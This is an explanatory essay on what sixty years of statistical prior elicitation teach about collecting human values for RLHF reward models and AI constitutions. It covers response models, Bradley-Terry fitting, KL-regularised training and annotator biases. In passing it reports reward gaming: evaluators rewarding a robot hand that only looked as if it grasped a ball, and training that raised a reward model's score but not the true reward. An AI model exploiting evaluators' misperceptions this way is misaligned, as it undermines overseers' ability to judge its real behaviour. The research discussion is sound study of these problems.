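# What Prior Elicitation Teaches About Getting Human Values into Reward Models and AI Constitutions

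## Eliciting beliefs and eliciting values

Prior elicitation is the practice of questioning experts in a structured way and expressing their knowledge as probability distributions. It dates from the 1960s and is used in Bayesian statistics, which starts from what people already believe about a quantity and revises that belief as data arrive. Developers of AI systems now face a similar task. They ask people what an AI system ought to do, then turn the answers into a model that scores the system's outputs or a written statement of principles, either of which can steer its training. Statisticians and psychologists have spent sixty years learning how questions mislead the people who answer them. Some of their findings should help with eliciting human values, but others depend on a kind of check that is not possible for values.

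### Priors, experts and facilitators

A prior distribution describes, in probabilities, what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Suppose a woman is about to open a café and wonders what share of her customers will order decaf. After years of working in other cafés, she expects about one in ten, and she is as confident as if she had watched twenty customers and seen two of them order it. On the first morning, two of her first five customers order decaf, or 40 per cent. Bayes's rule combines the prior with the data. In this simple case, that means adding the five real customers to the twenty imagined ones, which gives an estimate of four in twenty-five, or 16 per cent. Once 200 of 500 customers have ordered decaf, the prior hardly matters, and the estimate is just under 39 per cent.

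A prior matters most when data are scarce, which is when statisticians turn to experts. A trial for a rare disease, for example, may never recruit enough patients to settle the matter alone. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a mapping study of clinical trials, cites elicited priors for childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the arteries, and for juvenile dermatomyositis, which affects skin and muscle. In *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues note that analysts can also draw priors from published literature or earlier trials.

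An elicitation usually takes two people, an expert who knows the subject and a separate facilitator who designs and runs the exercise. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) adds a modeller, who will use the prior, and a statistician, who trains the expert in probability. The work is divided because experts seldom hold their knowledge in the form a model needs. This difficulty is central to *elicito* (2025), which describes a software package for elicitation. A paediatrician can guess how many children in ten will recover within six months, but she probably cannot name a coefficient on a log-odds scale, which may be what the model contains.

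### A short history, and a modest uptake

The idea that a probability can express one person's degree of belief goes back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Mikkola and colleagues date elicitation itself to Robert Winkler's work of 1967. O'Hagan (2019) recounts in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that statisticians began to take formal probability judgements seriously at about the time psychologists were finding out how badly people make them. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use when they judge under uncertainty, and the systematic errors, or biases, that result. One of the better-known errors is overconfidence. In some studies subjects gave ranges that they were 95 per cent sure contained the true value, but perhaps as few as 65 per cent of the ranges did. O'Hagan cautions that experimenters may have picked quantities with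 surprising values, which would explain part of the gap.

Facilitators guard against such errors with protocols that specify how to train experts, what to ask them and how much they may talk to each other. The Delphi method, which uses anonymous rounds, dates from the 1950s, before the findings about bias. Cooke's method and the Sheffield protocol were developed after those findings. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes such protocols as standard in high-stakes fields, and the European Food Safety Authority has recommended three of them.

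Mikkola and colleagues judge that few people who build Bayesian models use formal elicitation. Most set their priors ad hoc, from experience and published advice. The reviewers give three reasons, which they weight about equally. First, the methods are not good enough, because much of the research concerns a single parameter from a familiar family of distributions, while real models have many parameters that interact. Second, the tools are awkward. Someone building a model in Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian work, could not open an elicitation window for that model, and a fair test of whether elicitation helps would take skilled modellers weeks or months. Third, the field lacks a famous success that would attract money and people, but it can hardly produce one without better tools, a circularity the reviewers admit. They also say that this diagnosis is their own evaluation and is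 not based on a systematic study.

The two pictures are compatible, because a regulator assessing a nuclear plant or a food additive has time to spend a day with a facilitator and half a dozen experts, which an analyst with a deadline does not. But the best-developed elicitation methods therefore come from small, slow exercises, while AI developers collect answers on a much larger scale.

### Reward models and constitutions

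A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model with only that training tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including the harmful parts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of correcting this, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets it out in four steps:

1. People, known as annotators, compare or rank several responses to the same prompt.
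2. Where several annotators have judged the same responses, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the results. This is a second model, which gives a score to any response, including responses that no person has ever read.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and score, adjusts the language model until it produces responses that the reward model scores highly.

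Some newer methods train on the comparisons directly and skip the last two steps. They still need the comparisons.

Early work on learning from human preferences used the language of elicitation. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of film clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. They headed that step "Preference Elicitation" and the next one "Fitting the Reward Function". With language models, people compare passages of text instead. In his course on the method, Nathan Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

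Comparisons are also practical, because people can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. Collecting them is an industry in which, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, a small contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, under instructions full of corner cases. Annotators may record how strongly they prefer one response on an eight-point scale, but developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. Little of this is public, and as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

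A constitution, by contrast, is a written statement of principles used to train or guide an AI system. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes it as setting out what the system should prioritise, avoid and balance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that in constitutional training, people write the principles and an AI system uses them to give the feedback that annotators would otherwise provide. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that the texts OpenAI and Anthropic have published include objectives, prohibitions, rules for resolving conflicts and even character traits such as curiosity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can read and dispute a list of principles, whereas the choices of crowdworkers are opaque. No formula turns people's answers into a constitution, but somebody's values still have to go into it, and finding out what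 those values are requires asking.

| | Prior elicitation | Reward model | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A few experts, often four to eight | Paid annotators, sometimes users | The developer's staff, sometimes the public |
| The question | Where does this quantity probably lie? | Which response is better? | Which principles should the system follow? |
| The fitted object | A probability distribution | A model that scores any response | A text, with no fitting formula |
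| The check | Questions with known answers; perhaps, in time, the true value | Agreement with other annotators or with the developer's own labels | Debate, and tests of how the trained system behaves |
| The use | Bayesian analysis and decisions | Training an AI system | Training and guiding an AI system |

### The missing answer key

The main difference is in the row about checking. An estimate of a quantity can later prove right or wrong, but a value judgement has no outside answer to score it against. In July 2014 O'Hagan led five experts through an estimate of how many long-term health conditions people in Britain aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Somebody can check that estimate in 2035 by counting, but no future count will settle which goldfish poem was better.

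The mathematics of RLHF tends to hide this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman, Heitzig et al., 2024) points out that the methods assume people's choices reflect a true reward function, with some noise. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the methods back to control engineering, where success has a definite meaning, such as the least energy a physical system can use. The methods are now applied to language, where success has no such definite meaning.

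The contrast is less clear in practice. O'Hagan concedes that the true values of elicited quantities rarely become known, so some facilitators add seed questions, whose answers they already know, and judge experts by how they answer them. Much of what annotators judge is also factual. For example, a correct solution to a sum is better than an incorrect one regardless of anyone's preferences.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to look at, so their answers can be checked against the designers' own labels. In the second, their answers are evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, and these can also be checked, since a survey can get a community's opinions right or wrong. Only in the third role, where annotators have the authority to decide, is there no independent answer to check theirs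 against. Agreement among annotators is then no longer a sign of quality, because a representative group should disagree about as much as the population does. Developers seldom state which of these roles they intend.

An elicitation can fail in two ways. The fitted distribution may misstate what the expert believes, or the expert may believe something false. Outside facts can expose the second failure but help much less with the first. A good deal of the elicitation literature is about avoiding the first, and that work has an obvious counterpart for values. It does assume that the person has a view to report, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no view on value-laden questions until someone asks.

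### An early call for help

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), both then at OpenAI, argued that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers will ask people many questions and train a model on the answers. If people answered reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning. But people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some problems are too big for anyone to think through. The effect of these weaknesses will depend on how the question is asked. For example, "Do you prefer A or B?" may draw a worse answer on its own than when asked alongside a particular argument. Researchers need to run experiments with people to find out which wording works better.

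Irving and Askell did think that such questions have right answers in some sense, namely what a person would say with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. But nobody can look these answers up, and Irving and Askell doubted that the concept would apply well to actual human judgement.

The experiments they proposed involved no machine learning. Their main example was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner; they suggested putting people in all three roles. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, yet an experimenter needs to know the truth to tell whether the judge chose the honest side. They therefore proposed starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, then working towards value-laden questions. A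 facilitator's seed questions rest on the same assumption, that skill on questions with known answers predicts skill on questions with unknown ones. This assumption is much riskier when moving from facts to values than when moving from one estimate to a similar one. The same risk applies to their hope of finding "superjudges" to match the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's tournaments, who earned that name through years of predictions that could be checked against events.

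In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout. Practice rounds in an elicitation exist partly to expose such misunderstandings. The researchers used human debaters because the AI systems of 2019 could not argue in natural language. AI systems now can, but the reason for studying the judges still holds.

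Researchers have taken up parts of this call, but no established body of work applies elicitation protocols to reward modelling as a whole, so much of the case for using them there rests on analogy. The closest work draws on survey research. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat RLHF as a survey and find that it falls short of that field's standards, for instance in defining the population it represents. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, also regard preference modelling as survey design. In their experiments, training people or rewording the question changed the preferences they expressed. AI researchers who have used elicitation protocols, as in the studies that *Scalable Delphi* reviews, have mostly estimated risks such as cyberattack, which are quantities rather than values.

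At least one method applies directly to both prior elicitation and reward modelling. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) describes a way to recover a whole probability distribution from comparisons and rankings, assuming that each choice reflects an underlying score plus noise. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated experts, one of them a large language model, so how well it would work with tired, hurried or suggestible people remains an open question.

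## Turning answers into a distribution or a reward function

An expert gives a facilitator three numbers, but a Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every value the quantity might take. Similarly, an annotator gives a developer a set of choices, but RLHF needs a score for every response the system might produce. Filling in the rest requires a response model, which is an assumption about how beliefs or values turn into answers. This assumption is often wrong, and sometimes nobody states it.

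### Fitting a curve to three numbers

Suppose a paediatrician is estimating the average number of days that children take to recover from an infection. She thinks the figure is as likely to lie above 20 as below it, so 20 is her median. She gives one chance in four that it lies below 15 and one in four that it lies above 27, and these are her quartiles. The facilitator wants to express her belief as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has two adjustable numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The quartiles of a normal distribution always lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the facilitator needs

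μ − 0.674σ = 15, μ = 20, μ + 0.674σ = 27.

No normal distribution satisfies all three, because normal distributions are symmetric and her quartiles lie 5 days below the median and 7 days above it.

The usual solution is least squares, which picks the μ and σ that minimize the sum of the squared misses. Here the best mean is the average of her three answers, 20.7, and the best standard deviation is the distance between her quartiles divided by 1.349, or 8.9. The fitted curve has quartiles of 14.7 and 26.7. It is off by a third of a day at each quartile and by two-thirds of a day at the median. According to the 2021 review by Mikkola and colleagues, fitting a convenient curve like this has been the dominant approach since the field began. Facilitators often ask for more numbers than the curve needs, as here, so that they can see how well it fits.

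A good fit at three points is weak evidence about the rest of the curve. The normal distribution above gives a 1 per cent chance of a negative recovery time. A log-normal distribution, which can't go below zero and has a longer right-hand tail, fits her answers better, to within a tenth of a day. The two curves are nearly the same over the middle half of the range, but the recovery time with a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded is 41 days on the normal curve and 55 on the log-normal. She gave neither number, and the difference comes from the facilitator's choice of a family of curves.

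Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, gives a starker example. An expert reports a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.6745 and 0.6745, which match a standard normal distribution exactly. They also exactly match a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, which gives a 7 per cent chance of a value above 3, about fifty times the normal distribution's figure. Gosling finds that also asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles hardly helps to separate the two, because practically any symmetric single-peaked curve still fits once the facilitator allows for experts being a little imprecise. The tails rarely matter if plenty of data will follow, but they can decide the result if there is little data or the data surprise everyone.

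The choice of distribution family can also change the answers themselves. In *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, Dallow, Best and Montague (2017) describe experts at the drug company GSK who thought that a drug might do almost nothing but couldn't plausibly do harm. The standard methods used a single-peaked curve, and part of the fitted curve fell below zero. To remove that part, experts tended to shift the whole distribution towards better results. GSK's facilitators often did better with a two-peaked curve that had one peak near zero.

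### Treating the answers as evidence

Least squares offers no account of why the answers miss the curve. The alternative is to treat the expert's answers as noisy data about her belief and apply Bayes's rule to them. The facilitator starts with a prior over what she might believe, adds a response model, which gives the probability of each answer if she held a particular belief, and works out a posterior:

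p(belief | answers) ∝ p(belief) × p(answer 1 | question 1, belief) × p(answer 2 | question 2, belief) × …

The posterior describes what the facilitator knows about the expert's belief, and he can take the expert's prior from it. Suppose each of the paediatrician's numbers equals the one she has in mind plus a random error, typically of about 2 days. If the facilitator starts with no view of his own, the most probable curve is the one that least squares found, with a mean of 20.7 and a standard deviation of 8.9. Least squares gives the same answer as a response model whose errors are independent, normally distributed and of the same typical size, so a facilitator who uses it has in effect adopted that model. The Bayesian version also shows that three answers leave the mean uncertain by about 1.2 days and the standard deviation by about 2.1.

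An explicit response model lets a facilitator who thinks people are worse at judging extremes assign larger errors to those answers. Mikkola and colleagues point out that it also lets one posterior combine answers about a model's parameters with answers about things the expert has seen, such as how many patients recover. The response model also predicts what the expert might say next, so software can choose the question likely to be most informative. But somebody has to decide how noisy the expert's answers are, because that can't be estimated from three answers.

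### From choices to rewards

Annotators supply choices instead of quartiles. The Bradley-Terry model links those choices to rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance. Read backwards, the formula makes the reward gap equal to the logarithm of the odds. If people prefer A 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. A 90 per cent preference means a gap of 2.20, and 99 per cent means 4.60.

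To fit the rewards, the developer looks at each comparison and takes the probability that the formula gives to the choice the annotator made. Multiplying these together gives the likelihood, and training looks for the rewards that make it as large as possible. In practice this means minimising

loss = −Σ log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))].

If 75 of 100 annotators chose A over B, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3. Real datasets rarely contain a hundred judgements of the same pair, but the reward model is a neural network, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones.

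The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. If people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, and B to C 75 per cent of the time, the reward gaps add up to 2.20, and the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. This prediction can be wrong, for instance because A and C differ in tone in a way that neither differs from B. Fitting then produces a compromise, much as least squares did with the lopsided quartiles. A 75 per cent preference also gives the same reward gap whether all the annotators waver or a firm majority disagrees with a firm minority.

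### RLHF as a Bayesian update

The developer next trains the language model to produce responses that score well, but not at any price. *SuperHF* (2023) notes that maximising reward alone would lead the model to put all its probability on a single best response. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. For a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

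(average of r(x,y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses. It is zero only when the two models match. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

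The best possible π has a simple form. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the quantity to maximise, and π_ref cancels, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training can't change the first term. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π*, or

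π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Bayes's rule also multiplies a prior by the weight of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Suppose the reference model would give response A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent, and A's reward is higher than B's by ln 3. With β at 1, the odds on A are multiplied by 3, from 1:9 to 3:9, so A appears 25 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5, the original odds are multiplied by 9, to 9:9, so A appears half the time.

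The algebra is exact, but the comparison with elicitation is looser than it looks. In prior elicitation, people's answers supply the prior and data later revise it, whereas in RLHF the prior comes from a model trained to predict text and people's answers are used to revise it. No one has observed data with a likelihood of exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues describe the "evidence" as an assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. By choosing β, the developer also decides how much this evidence counts, a choice statisticians don't normally have with observations. The formula also describes where training would end if it ran to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty on divergence often made little difference compared with stopping training at the same divergence. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score but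 not the true reward.

### Fitting a belief from comparisons

The two fitting problems meet in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025), which treats an expert's belief as a kind of reward. The expert sees two possible values, x and x′, and says which is more probable. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of her probability density in the place of the reward:

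P(x chosen over x′) = p(x)^(1/s) / (p(x)^(1/s) + p(x′)^(1/s)).

The number s measures how noisy her choices are. Suppose she chooses x over x′ 75 per cent of the time. If s is 1, she considers x three times as probable as x′; if s is 2, she considers it nine times as probable. The facilitator can't infer s from her comparisons, so he or she has to know it beforehand.

An expert who chose with perfect consistency would reveal less about her beliefs. Mikkola and colleagues proved in 2024 that choices without noise reveal only the order in which she ranks the possible values, and countless distributions share that order. When her choices are noisy, the facilitator learns how much more probable she finds one value than another from how often she picks the less probable one.

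Reward models have the same limitation, but it does less harm there. If annotators are noisier than the formula assumes, every reward gap shrinks by the same factor, and a developer who tunes β by trial and error will compensate without noticing. In a prior, the same shrinkage changes how confident the expert appears, and her confidence is much of what the facilitator wanted to know. If her belief is a normal distribution and she is twice as noisy as the facilitator assumed, the fitted curve will have twice the correct variance, and its standard deviation will be 41 per cent too large.

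The 2025 method starts from the values that the expert picks. These cluster where she thinks the truth lies, but they spread too widely, because she can choose only from the candidates the facilitator offers and sometimes picks the less probable one. Mikkola and colleagues proved that, when the candidates are evenly spread, the slope of her log density at any point equals the slope of the log density of her picks, multiplied by a positive factor. This factor varies from point to point, and the method estimates it from the comparisons. They tested the method on simulated experts, with 1,000 comparisons for each dimension of the belief. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. On five targets with two or four dimensions, the error was less than half that of the 2024 method. On a sixteen-dimensional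 target, it was only slightly lower, at 5.00 compared with 5.50.

Answering this many comparisons would exhaust a real expert. Four thousand, enough for a belief about four parameters, would take 33 hours at thirty seconds each. The 2025 paper recovers simple two-dimensional shapes from a few hundred comparisons, but the method needs careful tuning with fewer than about 100 per dimension. Rankings carry more information. In the 2024 tests, the error on a crescent-shaped target was 0.70 after a hundred pairwise comparisons and 0.17 after a hundred rankings of five items, though ranking five items is harder than comparing two. In another test, the language model Claude 3 Haiku stood in for the expert and answered 220 comparisons about houses in California. The fitted distribution resembled real housing data in several respects. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because nobody knows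 what the model's own "belief" was.

The method needs many comparisons, so it suits a workforce of annotators better than one busy specialist. The 2025 paper suggests applying it to responses from a pretrained model. One person's comparisons would then yield a distribution over the responses that person favours, which amounts to a reward model. The proposal is only theoretical so far, and it uses one person's data rather than data pooled from several people.

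### When belief and desire mix

People's answers often depend on both their beliefs and their values, but all of these prior elicitation methods assume that answers depend only on beliefs, and all of these reward modelling methods assume that they depend only on values.

A facilitator can estimate someone's probability for an event by asking what she would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens. In 1988 Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that her answer can also depend on what she stands to gain or lose from the event. Suppose a researcher gives her company's drug a 60 per cent chance of success, and success would make her so rich that an extra pound would be worth only half as much to her as it would if the drug failed. Her fair price for the ticket is then (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1), or about 43 pence. A facilitator who treated that price as her probability would record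 43 per cent instead of 60.

Asking her directly may produce the opposite error. GSK used formal elicitation for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. Dallow and colleagues report from experience that in early trials, with little data available, experts without careful guidance could give the effect they hoped for instead of the one they expected. They didn't measure how much this changed the estimates. GSK's facilitators listen for this bias in the way experts talk, ask for their scientific reasoning, and show them the recorded success rates of drugs at the same stage, which give the facilitators solid evidence to point to.

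Reward modelling has the reverse problem. The developer wants to know what annotators value, but their answers also depend on what they believe. An annotator may choose a response because she wrongly thinks it is accurate, and the reward model will then learn to favour the error. The developer can at least catch such mistakes by checking responses against outside facts.

### What annotators believe about the AI system

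In one early experiment, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that developers credit an evaluator's approval to what she believed the hand was doing, rather than to what it actually did. If the developer knows she believed the hand was grasping the ball, her approval is good evidence that she values grasping.

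In their theory, an evaluator sees a clip, forms a belief about how strongly each of several features is present, and gives a score:

score = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (how much she values it).

If the developer knows her beliefs, the scores form a set of linear equations with the values as unknowns. These equations may have more than one solution. Suppose she believes that a firm grip and a smooth movement are equally present in every clip she sees. Her scores then reveal only the sum of the two values, which isn't enough once the robot can do one without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the clips cover every combination of features that can occur.

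The theory depends on knowing the evaluator's exact scores and every feature she thinks in, which is a lot to require. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of those features, but they show that a richer set would also work if a linear map translates it into hers. They suggest building this richer set from the internal workings of a large AI model. Their account of the problem is sound, but they ran no experiments, so their solution is untested.

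Annotators also have beliefs about what the system is capable of. Suppose an annotator compares two clips of a self-driving car, one on a quick road along a cliff and the other on a slow road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so the right preference depends on how well the car will drive after training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) include these beliefs in the response model. Their annotator judges each action by how things would go if the system then behaved as she expects. They prove that if a wrong expectation makes her misjudge the value of an action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.9, the maximum loss is ten times her error. The proof covers simple systems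 and noiseless choices.

In their simulations, an agent crossed a small grid with cliffs, and a fixed share of its moves were random. Training usually worked best when the annotator had correct beliefs about the agent, but not always. When half the moves were random, training on the preferences of an annotator who knew this gave an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 with an annotator who expected perfection. When only a tenth of the moves were random, training with the annotator who expected perfection gave the better return, 3.11 against 1.47.

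Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real people's preferences. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Beliefs about capability do seem to shift preferences, but this study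 gives only a rough estimate of how much.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators clips of how the current system behaves before they judge it. They warn that a developer could mislead by choosing flattering clips, and advise drawing them from the system's ordinary behaviour.

### Changing the people to fit the model

If the response model is false, the developer can look for a better one or, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, try to change how people answer. Their participants played a delivery game in which a van loses a point per move, gains one per coin, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers considered two rules that people might follow. Under the score rule, which most RLHF methods assume, people prefer the route that has collected more points so far. Under the regret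 rule, they prefer the route with better decisions, taking into account what the van could still earn. A van that has picked up a coin but turned away from its destination does well under the score rule and badly under the regret rule.

The researchers tried three interventions. The first displayed each route's score or regret beside it, which isn't possible in real use because the developer doesn't yet know the reward. The second trained people to work out one of the two figures and choose by it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" for the score rule or "better decision-making" for the regret rule. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game made choices in a different game, set in space. The table shows the share of choices that agreed with the rule.

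| Intervention | Rule | People (treated / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | Score | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
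| New question | Score | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training and displaying the figures both had clear effects within the same game (p < 0.01). The new question worked only for the score rule (p < 0.05). These p-values are probably too low, because the tests count individual answers, and in the training experiment only ten people gave each group's nearly 500 answers. The researchers also discarded and replaced many participants who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment.

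One objection is that this trains people to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a reward, not the reward itself. That claim is reasonable for their game, because they taught everyone the reward beforehand and nobody already had settled views about the game's virtual sheep. If annotators were expressing their own values, a researcher would struggle to tell whether training had changed those values or only how people expressed them.

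The training for the score rule looks most open to the objection. Its participants answered "which path has the highest score so far?", which is a question about arithmetic and no longer about preference, and they were told not to favour a route because it looked promising. When asked afterwards how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 4.2. People trained on the regret rule averaged 6.3 for theirs. Even without training, people's choices had agreed with the regret rule more often than with the score rule. So training on the score rule taught people to set aside something they cared about, while training on the regret rule mostly helped them apply a standard they already held.

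Better agreement with a rule didn't guarantee a better reward model either. When the researchers fitted rewards under the score rule, answers from people trained on that rule gave worse results than the control group's. The cause may have been the selection of route pairs rather than the training. Fitting rewards under the score rule requires certain informative pairs, which the random selection had left out, and results improved for every group once the researchers added 50 artificial ones. Still, a developer who checked only whether annotators followed the rule would have missed the worse results.

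The objection can't rule out all training, because facilitators train experts too. When GSK first asked for medians and quartiles, some experts misunderstood the terms so badly that their fitted curves were U-shaped and looked nothing like their beliefs. Teaching an expert what a quartile is doesn't change her opinion of a drug. Training becomes a problem when it teaches respondents which answer to give rather than what the question means. Asking them afterwards whether they agree with the rule is a rough test of this, and it adds only one question. The regret training passes this test, but the score training doesn't.

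People find the regret rule hard to apply. In the follow-up with the second game, those trained on it agreed with it strongly (6.6 out of 7) but rated their ability to work it out at 4.6, compared with 6.0 for the score rule. Their choices did not move any closer to the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation. The two rules largely coincide for single chatbot replies, so the choice between them matters most when annotators judge long tasks with many steps.

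A developer who rejects the training could still borrow the experiment's design. The researchers taught participants the reward first, so they could check both the response model and the rewards fitted with it against a known answer. In their 2021 review, Mikkola and colleagues propose a similar test for priors, training people on data from a known distribution and then checking whether the elicitation recovers it. Neither test can show that people consult their own values the way they apply a scoring system they have just learned. But a response model that fails even with a taught reward is unlikely to do better with people's own values.

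## Anchors, order and wording

Random error in people's answers is fairly easy to handle, because a response model can allow for it and collecting more answers averages it out. But a number mentioned in the question, or the order of the options, can shift everyone's answers in the same direction, and collecting more answers then only makes the wrong result look more certain. Prior elicitation mainly tries to prevent this by designing questions to keep such influences out. Many of the same influences are present in annotation screens, and some are stronger there.

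### Four biases and three classroom experiments

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan says four biases matter most when people judge probabilities: anchoring, availability, the range-frequency compromise and overconfidence. He illustrates three of them with exercises from his training courses.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. O'Hagan told people that 18.8 million respondents to the 2011 census in England and Wales had either named a religion other than Christianity or said they had none. He asked how likely it was that more than 8 million of them were Muslim, and asked the same question about 2 million. About 90 people got the 8 million question first, and about 90 got the 2 million question first. They saw the second question only after answering the first, and they couldn't go back. People who started with 8 million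 gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. This held in all ten courses where he asked the questions, apart from one reversal in one course.

People seem to have anchored on the number in the question rather than on their previous answer. A total above 8 million is less likely than a total above 2 million, so people asked about 8 million first should have given a lower first probability. If they had anchored on that probability, their next answer would have been lower too, but it was higher. Some of the effect may be reasonable, since people could take the number as a hint, but part of their answer still came from the facilitator.

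People judge an event to be more probable when examples of it come easily to mind, an effect called availability. O'Hagan ran no experiment on this, but he notes that plane crashes make headlines while the far more common car crashes rarely do. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes an expert who has just seen a patient develop blood clots on a new drug and so overestimates the risk. Experts also tend to remember evidence they helped to produce.

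The range-frequency compromise is people's tendency to spread probability too evenly among categories, which makes their answers depend on how the facilitator defined the categories. O'Hagan gave people China's medal counts from past summer Olympics and asked for probabilities for the next total. In one version, the last category was "less than 60", which received an average probability of 0.077. The other version split that category into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50", which together got 0.104, about a third more for the same outcome.

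In the taxi exercise, which concerned overconfidence, people imagined driving a customer 22 miles to Heathrow on a Friday evening, a trip that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. O'Hagan asked for a time they were 95 per cent sure of beating and a "plausible" upper limit they were almost sure of beating. Whichever he asked for first, the average answer was about 90 minutes. People seem to have given a time that felt very safe, with the 95 per cent figure making little difference. If so, some overconfidence arises because people can't tell a 5 per cent risk from a 1 per cent one. O'Hagan suggests other causes too, including anchoring on an earlier best guess and pressure on experts to look expert.

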